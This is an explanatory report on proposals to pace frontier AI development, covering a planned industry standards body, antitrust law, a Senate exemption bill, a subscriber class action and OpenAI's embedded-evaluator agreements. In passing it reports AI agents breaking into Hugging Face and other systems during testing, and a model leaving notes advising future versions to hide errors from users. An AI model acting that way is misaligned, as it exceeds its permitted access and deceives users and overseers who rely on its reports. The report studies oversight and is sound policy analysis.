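- Democratic coordination: frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.
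- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it will be to verify.

The embedded evaluators would help the coordination step by letting each company trust that the others were keeping their promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He would prefer regulation that covers every American frontier developer, including those unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

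Democratic coordination would require companies to align two things, their safety standards and some limit on speed. A common standard for testing a model need not reveal anyone's plans. A speed limit is different, because somebody has to measure each company's speed. What they would need to see depends on the rule. These are three possibilities, not proposals from the essay:

| Possible limit | What companies would agree on | What somebody would have to see |
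|---|---|---|
| Minimum time for safety work | A number of weeks between the end of training and release | Training and release dates |
| Maximum growth in training compute | A yearly percentage | The size of each run and the chips used for it |
| Maximum use of AI in AI research | A share of research work and a way to measure it | Internal research records |

Each rule requires information that the Forum's agreement does not cover. Evaluators could see that information inside each company and report only whether the company had complied, so rivals would not have to exchange it. The companies would still have to agree on the limit.

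The choice of limit would also affect who stays ahead. Suppose company A trains its models with 100 units of compute and company B with 60. If both increase their compute by a permitted 50 percent a year, they will reach 150 and 90 after one year, and the gap will widen from 40 to 60. B can't catch up while both grow at that limit, but it could close the gap entirely if the rule instead capped every company at 150 units. The chief executives of A and B could therefore both sincerely support pacing but disagree about which rule to adopt.

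By the end of November, the emphasis had moved towards governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the coordination step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, whereas the September version began with the companies. It outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. It also lists voluntary actions Anthropic has taken towards them. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law would bind companies that refuse to join.

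### How rivals responded

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. The programme OpenAI announced in November gives outsiders less than the employee-like access he had promised, according to researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work, and pointed to his own plan for a standards body.

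Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. This proposal is much weaker than Amodei's because it would leave both of his concerns largely unaddressed. A company could still use a model it withheld from customers to build the next one, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing.

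Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes Meta's view that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. But Meta has signed both the Forum's agreement and the White House accord, so it evidently accepts some joint arrangements. Leaving safety to each company works best when a company bears the consequences of its own mistakes, but those mistakes can also affect others, as when OpenAI's agents broke into somebody else's systems in July.

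Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that would be slowing down.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis published a proposal for a standards body in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator of American brokerage firms that is funded by those firms and overseen by the government. The new body would test frontier models for deception and for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. TechCentral reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States.

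Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares other chief executives' proposals by the institutions they resemble. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from its first day. Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programmes.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea derived from Hassabis's proposal. Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. They include the tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the claim in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that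 talks began before Amodei's essay. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), published by The Next Web, repeats the account and notes that the publication had not verified it.

According to these sources, SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, decide what qualifications auditors need, define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice, and support outside organisations that test models before release. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives this list in English.

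Of SAFA's reported functions, defining the commitments would come closest to a joint review. SAFA would have to compare how each company uses "before deployment" to decide what the phrase should mean. It might also notice that two companies' conditions for pausing could never both take effect. None of the reported functions involves chips, electricity or training schedules, so SAFA would not find two developers counting on the same power station.

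SAFA would also lack much of what gives FINRA its authority. American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules. The three companies first wanted federal oversight for SAFA too. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed new oversight, and that the White House told the three companies to reach an industry consensus first. Without government backing, SAFA could probably expel a member but could not stop that member from selling its models.

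The working group has not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government already has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, but some members think, with some justification, that it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

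If SAFA and the government centre both test, it might be sensible for the government to test for abilities that require secret knowledge to judge, such as help with nuclear weapons, and for SAFA to test for the rest. Each would need to know what the other had tested, or both could skip an ability because they assumed the other had covered it.

Some people could be involved on several sides. The possible scientific advisers reportedly include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. If Barnes took the role, SAFA would be taking advice from METR's chief executive while deciding what qualifications METR needed. This overlap partly reflects how few people have the necessary experience. 李 reports that the group had not formally approached everyone on its lists.

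Membership is unsettled too. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably not be in the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards might still apply to them later if their models passed a capability threshold, which SAFA would set.

By early December, with the target date for SAFA's launch close, none of the three companies appears to have announced that it had opened.

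### The Paris call

In a separate agreement in November 2026, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with ten AI companies that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signatories also promised to disclose their frontier models' capabilities and risks, and to develop common technical standards.

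Unlike SAFA, the call includes smaller companies and governments from the start. But Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it. If SAFA opens, Anthropic and OpenAI will be helping to write two sets of standards, only one of them with Google. The promises to disclose risks and capabilities don't obviously cover training schedules or capacity, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce them.

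The promise to shut systems down shows how a common rule can suit some developers better than others. Anthropic can switch off a model that runs on servers it controls. Mistral publishes many of its models for anyone to download and can't switch off the copies. Mistral signed anyway, so the promise may apply only to systems that a company runs itself, or the companies may understand it differently.

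### Whether the largest developers would write everyone's rules

Cohere's Aidan Gomez, who objects to the leading developers' safety proposals, has accused those developers of forming a "cartel". His company's support for the Paris call suggests that he doesn't object to common standards as such. In the blog post that The Straits Times quotes, he accepts that AI needs guardrails and asks who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests they protect.

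One problem is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small developers. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with $100 million. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams they need. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would therefore kill new companies early, and that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's and OpenAI's business.

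Open-model developers could also fail a standard written with closed models in mind. For example, Anthropic could easily follow a rule that requires a company to monitor how customers use its model, but a developer whose users run the model on their own computers could not. The three companies preparing SAFA all sell access to closed models, so they might write such a rule without intending to exclude anyone.

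Critics also distrust the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead of OpenAI when Amodei called for a slowdown. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Such motives are a good reason not to let the companies judge for themselves how much coordination is necessary, though they don't make the safety arguments wrong.

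Hassabis's proposal exempted start-ups and academic systems, gave independent experts a majority on the board and reserved a place for open-source representatives. Anthropic's June proposal for legislation also used size thresholds to spare smaller developers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic suggested reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. The rules would then cover a small company with a dangerous model, which makes sense for safety but gives small companies less reassurance.

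Testing before release matters more for open models, which is a good reason not to exempt them altogether. A developer that finds a serious flaw in a closed model can restrict access the same day, but it can't take back an open model that people have already downloaded.

These replies address cost better than they address Gomez's complaint. An open-model developer that SAFA exempts in 2027 saves money that year, but if its next model crosses the threshold in 2028, it will have to follow rules that three competitors wrote without it. The independent majority and the open-source seat in Hassabis's plan would help, though the reports on SAFA don't establish that it will keep either. SAFA could also give exempt developers a vote on the threshold and the tests from the beginning.

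## What competition law allows

American competition law, or antitrust law, lets rivals cooperate on safety but restricts what they may agree to do and what information they may share. A joint review that covers release dates and capacity therefore carries more legal risk than the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks.

The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its Section 1 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts ban only unreasonable restraints. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

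Suppose two developers share the cost of a laboratory that tests whether models can help someone make a pathogen. Each can still release its models whenever it likes, so a court would apply the rule of reason and probably allow the arrangement. If the two developers promise each other not to release a model before June, a court could treat the promise as a limit on output and rule it illegal, even if both spent the extra months testing.

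Customers who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can collect three times their loss. If the agreement cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $600 million instead of $200 million. State attorneys general can also sue, and Felstead notes that they can do so even if federal agencies choose not to.

Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. That is possible, but a company's lawyers could hardly rely on it. The ruling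 is less of a problem for shared tests, because developers could argue that these lead to better products, a benefit that courts recognise under the rule of reason.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a developer that pauses alone doesn't violate it. For the test-triggered pauses that Alaga and Schuett proposed, Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself, more if they all sign contracts with the same auditor, and most if they sign a formal agreement with one another. The notices, inspections and penalties that would make rivals trust a pause are also good evidence of an agreement to pause.

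Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, finds a similar problem in OpenAI's charter. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But it would need the other project's consent to assist it, and a court might see the resulting agreement as an illegal limit on output. A safety plan that relied on this commitment could therefore fail even if OpenAI meant to keep it.

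### Sharing information without promising anything

Companies can break Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never promise to do anything with it. The arrangement to exchange is itself an agreement, and a court can judge its effects under the rule of reason. A court can also treat the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement on prices or output.

Suppose developer A plans to release a model in March because it fears that B will release one in April. If A learns that B won't be ready until July, it may wait until June. Neither company has promised anything, but customers would get A's model three months later than planned. Someone worried about safety might welcome the delay if A used it for testing, but under competition law it would count as a harm.

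Two timber cases from the 1920s help show which exchanges of information are legally risky. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), hardwood producers sent their trade association detailed reports on sales, stocks and expected production, and the association circulated the results with warnings against overproduction. The Supreme Court found this illegal. Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, it allowed another association to circulate average costs and figures on past sales. The Court confirmed in *United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging information is not illegal per se, and that much depends on the structure of the industry and the kind of information.

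A capacity plan is much more like the hardwood producers' reports than the flooring makers' averages. It concerns the future, it belongs to one identifiable company, and customers can't see it. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so each could easily adjust to what it learned about the others.

Using a third party doesn't solve the problem if the details get back to rivals. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed cost, price and output data from competing meat processors and sold them reports based on it. A reviewer that sent every developer a table of the others' planned capacity in gigawatts could face a similar lawsuit.

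### Sorting a joint review by legal risk

The risks below apply to developers that exchange the material directly, without a court ruling or official assurance to rely on. They are estimates based on the principles above, because no court has ruled on most of these exchanges between AI developers.

| Material | What a rival could learn | Risk | Safer way to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat data, such as a new jailbreak | How to block an attack | Low | Share only the technical details |
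| Safety methods, including failed ones | How another developer protects its models, and sometimes what it is building | Low to moderate | Leave each developer free to choose its own methods |
| Test results on unreleased models | That a model exists, what it can do and roughly when it will be ready | Moderate to high | Give the results only to the model's developer |
| Training and release dates | When to expect new competition | High | Have a reviewer check whether the schedule leaves enough weeks for testing |
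| Compute and capacity | How much a rival can offer, and when | High | Report only a total, or a conflict over one site |

Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 exercise to released models because they feared regulators would object to anything more. The practical problems of testing a rival's unreleased model could also explain this limit.

Sharing low-risk material can still raise competition law problems if the developers use it to keep others out. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. The newsletter also reports an argument that Anthropic's Project Glasswing could violate Section 1. The project gives a group of companies exclusive access to a powerful Anthropic model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. A group that shared a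 useful defence only with its own members could face the same objection.

Federal guidance for health care once set fairly exact conditions for collecting rivals' data. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. A total of five developers' planned gigawatts would not meet these conditions because it concerns future plans. It would also fail if one developer accounted for 40 percent of the total. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so even a survey that met every condition would no longer be formally protected.

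### How antibody makers shared capacity plans in 2020

Six drug companies got official clearance to compare part of their capacity plans during the Covid-19 pandemic. The clearance came in a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge conduct that companies propose. Barnett (2020) requested the letter on 15 July for Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK, in *COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter*. Delrahim (2020), who ran the department's Antitrust Division, replied eight days later that it did not intend to challenge the proposed conduct.

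Each company was preparing to make antibody treatments without knowing whose would work. Antibodies come from cells grown in steel tanks of up to 20,000 litres. Few plants could do this on an industrial scale, and adapting one to a new antibody could take several months. By one estimate, Americans would need at least 25 million doses to treat Covid-19, which was more than any company could have made alone. In 2019, 53 million antibody doses were sold in the United States for all diseases, only about twice that number.

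Suppose one company had a suitable plant free in October and another company's treatment won approval that month. If the second company heard about the plant only then, it would lose months adapting it. If it had known in July, it could have worked out in advance how to use the plant. The companies therefore asked to exchange:

- technical details of their plants, including the total capacity that might be available, the type of tank, when it would be free and who owned it;
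- technical information about their own manufacturing processes and those of their contractors;
- the source and amount of the raw materials and supplies available for these treatments.

The companies agreed that in this exchange they would not discuss the cost of inputs or production, the price of treatments, the commercial terms of supply contracts, or whether and how to deal with particular customers. Each company would decide alone whether to invest in more capacity. The exchange would end when it was no longer needed to deal with the pandemic, and the letter would not cover any other collaboration.

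Delrahim read "total potential capacity" in the companies' request more narrowly than the wording required, to mean only the capacity that each would consider making available for Covid-19 antibodies. He also noted that they did not propose to exchange research plans, marketing strategies, or capacity and output for their other biological drugs. Some of them competed to treat asthma, leukaemia and other diseases, so a company that knew a rival's total capacity might have guessed how much the rival could sell in those markets.

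The department applied the rule of reason and concluded that the exchange was likely to increase output of urgently needed treatments and unlikely to lead to collusion or weaken the companies' incentive to develop their own treatments. Its clearance lasted one year, though the companies could ask for more time. Law360's *DOJ Gives Antitrust Shield To Big Pharma's Virus Info Sharing* quotes the letter's warning that the department would be concerned if the companies jointly moved capacity away from other antibody treatments to reduce output or raise prices, or if the move divided markets between them.

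The letter is a good precedent for a review that helps AI developers build more. Suppose developer A will have electricity at a new site in March but no chips until June, while B will have chips in March but no electricity until June. A reviewer who saw both plans could suggest that B install its chips at A's site, so that computing starts three months earlier. But the letter would not support telling both developers to wait until June so that neither got ahead.

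It would also be harder to limit what AI developers disclose. The drug companies shared information about capacity they had set aside for a product none of them was yet selling. A frontier developer can use the same chips to train its next model, serve today's customers or run safety tests, so a rival that knew its total capacity would learn about its whole business. The developer could instead report only the sites where it was waiting for power, or only the compute reserved for testing. The drug companies planned to exchange their information directly, but AI developers could be more cautious and give theirs to a reviewer, without ever seeing one another's.

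### Existing protections and their gaps

Several laws and official statements offer companies some protection, but none covers everything in a joint review.

| Protection | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the government pay only actual damages | Excludes agreements that restrict output |
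| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present intentions about a specific proposal | Does not stop states or customers from suing |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Assurance that properly designed sharing of technical threat data is unlikely to cause concern | Does not settle how companies may coordinate release dates, output or pace |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for sharing cyber threat indicators and defences | Does not clearly cover other AI risks |
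| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A defence for companies carrying out an agreement that the government sponsors | The government has to start and supervise the agreement |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act defines joint research to include theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so two developers that compared failed safety projects might qualify. If they notified the government on time and later lost a lawsuit, they would owe the $200 million in the earlier example rather than $600 million. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow limits on output too, if developers can link them to a specific danger and the limits are temporary, transparent and open to review. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the act's current protection as only partial.

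The act also limits damages against organisations that write technical standards, provided their procedures are open and balanced, but the limit doesn't cover the companies that take part. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up their planned standards body with closed membership, the body might not qualify either.

The 2014 joint statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission is much better suited to sharing information about jailbreaks and other attacks than to sharing plans. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, it covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, as distinct from prices, costs, output and strategic plans. The 2015 act gives stronger protection because Congress passed it as an exemption. However, its original term ended in September 2025, and ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that political objections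 were holding up a long-term renewal.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides for voluntary agreements. Many of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, but this section has no expiry date. The government must first find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in August 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. A similar agreement could cover both safety and capacity plans and, unlike a business review letter, would protect developers against private lawsuits. But the government would have to want one, and officials would take part in the meetings.

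Companies also used to have general guidance on working with competitors, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024, saying it was out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal and now chairs the commission, complained that it "left millions of businesses in the dark". The two agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May. They had apparently not issued one by mid-November, when competition experts were still asking for guidance.

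Restoring the old text would not help the largest developers much. Under it, regulators generally would not challenge collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market, or research projects that left at least three comparable independent efforts. A collaboration between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly exceed the first limit, and it would be hard to find three comparable efforts outside the group. aicentral reports that the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, recommended a 25 percent limit for research collaborations, which would probably exclude them too.

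### European rules

The European Union's main prohibition is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers looser coordination as well as formal agreements. If a company privately tells a rival its future prices or output, regulators can treat the exchange as a restriction of competition "by object", without proving its effects. Even one disclosure can be enough, because the law presumes that a company still active in the market will use the information unless it publicly distances itself or reports the exchange. Aggregated or old data is less risky. Companies can defend a restriction if it is necessary to improve products or promote technical progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, and competition survives. EU law also has an exemption for joint research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes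 the exemption's reasoning that such work is most useful when companies contribute complementary skills or assets. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and an American exemption would not protect a developer in Europe.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would exempt some AI safety cooperation from antitrust law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six dangers:

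- hostile states stealing, copying or developing AI in ways that threaten national security;
- AI that substantially helps someone build or use biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that people can no longer properly monitor, control or switch off;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
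- weak protection against unauthorised access that could lead to the other dangers or benefit a hostile state.

Under the bill, companies could share information about these dangers and help each other address them. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI to reduce the dangers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, describes only the information sharing, but the power to agree on delays is much more significant. Before starting an agreed delay, companies would have to tell the head of the Antitrust Division which danger they meant to reduce and how far the restriction would go. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

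To rely on the exemption, a company that was sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That could be difficult if a delay also saved the company a lot of money. The exemption's information-sharing provision does not permit price-fixing, market division, boycotts or the exchange of prices and costs. The attorney general could also sue to stop cooperation likely to make the dangers worse overall.

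In June, Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier version that gave the government more control, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Companies would have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission as well, and either agency could have sought an injunction if it decided that their conduct was unreasonably anticompetitive. The Senate version leaves out the commission and requires the attorney general to show that the cooperation increases the dangers, unless the companies fail to prove their good faith and purpose.

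Both versions would keep the notices secret. This protects developers' plans, but customers might never learn that a developer had agreed with a rival to delay a model.

The bill would cover only part of a joint review. Developers could probably compare containment methods or tests for dangerous abilities, and perhaps the compute reserved for those tests. If two of them were counting on the same power station, the bill would not help, because a shortage of electricity is not one of the six dangers.

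Google supported the bill, and Capitol Releases quotes a Google executive saying it would give the industry clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards. Later reports are hard to reconcile. In September, Asianet Newsable, again relaying Bloomberg, reported that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill, according to one unnamed person. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but its headline suggests that the exemption may not have survived later negotiations. The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December.

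### Requests for a waiver and officials' replies

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government should help AI companies discuss safety, or at least make such discussions possible. It would not need to take part, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, also told reporters that the company needed no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, and compared this to safety cooperation between airlines.

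Amodei and OpenAI may both be right, because their statements cover different things. OpenAI can let outside evaluators in and share safety tests without a waiver. Amodei also wants developers to coordinate the pace of AI progress, which is much harder to defend under Section 1. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. That sounds broader than the narrow waiver Amodei had described.

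Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He accused the companies of "moat digging", or asking for barriers that would keep out new competitors. Since he also defended the old guidance, he seems to object more to an exemption than to helping companies understand the law.

Mondaq describes similar doubts among three other current and former officials. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for safety cooperation and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said developers don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that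 the law already deals with dangerous or defective products.

Woodward's offer is useful, but a meeting gives a company no legal protection. Kanter's view is convincing when each company can fix its own product, but less so when a developer wants to delay a model and expects a less careful rival to release one first.

### The September class action

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide.

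In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) explains that the complaint relies mostly on the events of 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours. It also cites a July statement by senior employees of several developers, who acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

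The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects joint lobbying even when its aim is to reduce competition, so the July statement may be weak evidence. The plaintiffs' main argument, which resembles the Supreme Court's answer to the engineers, is that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

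The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and public praise for an essay doesn't establish one. None of the reported replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis includes a date, a limit on training or a promise to wait for the others. They would also have to show that they lost something because of the agreement, and not because a company such as OpenAI paused after its own accidents.

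The court does not appear to have ruled on these questions by early December. If it lets the case continue, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about the slowdown and perhaps about the planned standards body. Plaintiffs in a future case could also ask for a joint reviewer's files. The reviewer would therefore need to record what each developer was told and that each made its own decisions.

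### Whether an exemption is necessary

Supporters of an exemption argue that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation even when the companies would win in court. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the Senate bill for this reason. A cautious developer may skip a joint safety project rather than spend years defending it. Official guidance could reduce that worry, but only Congress can prevent private lawsuits or make a coordinated pause lawful if a court considers the pause illegal per se.

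Critics doubt that developers would use an exemption only for safety. The largest companies could delay an expensive model together and describe the delay as a precaution. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

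Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought Congress might write rules that soon went out of date, whereas agencies can amend guidance more easily. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names, so their arguments are useful but their answers are weak evidence of opinion in the field.

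Congress could instead require every frontier developer to stop when its model reaches a defined level of danger. Felstead notes that companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. For a coordinated pause, this seems better than an exemption, since it would also bind unwilling developers. But Congress would have to agree on the threshold, and Felstead doubted in June that such a law would pass soon.

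A joint review needs much less from Congress, because it can find conflicts without asking anyone to slow down. Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on an arrangement in which a third party compares their capacity plans, reports only totals and specific conflicts, and leaves each company to decide what to build. No frontier developer appears to have announced such a request. The antibody makers got their answer in eight days under a special emergency procedure, but an ordinary request would probably take months.

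## Outside evaluators and governments as readers of several plans

Rival developers can each show their plans to the same outsider without showing them to one another. The outsider acts as a trusted intermediary if it releases only the results all the developers have agreed to. Evaluators and governments are the obvious candidates for this role because they already see some of the material a joint review would need.

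Suppose developers A, B and C each tell a reader how many outside evaluators they plan to bring in next March, and the answers are 10, 12 and 8. If only 20 qualified people are available, the reader can tell all three that their plans together require 30. A can then work out that B and C want 20 between them, but not how many each wants.

A reader of several plans needs permission to compare them. Confidentiality agreements commonly let a firm use a client's information only for that client's work. An evaluator with contracts at developers A and B might notice that both are counting on the same ten people but be unable to tell either of them.

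### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. Apollo studies whether models scheme, Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models. The table draws on the evaluators' own announcements and on passages of OpenAI's post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

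| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and can redact evidence |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Covers much less than METR had proposed |
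| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, some internal tests and safety documents, for six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Models' internal workings | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo has a concrete reason to look for subversion. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites an earlier OpenAI finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors from users.

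The evaluators' reporting rights are broader than their access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits the conclusions. Transluce has a similar right. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers compute costs.

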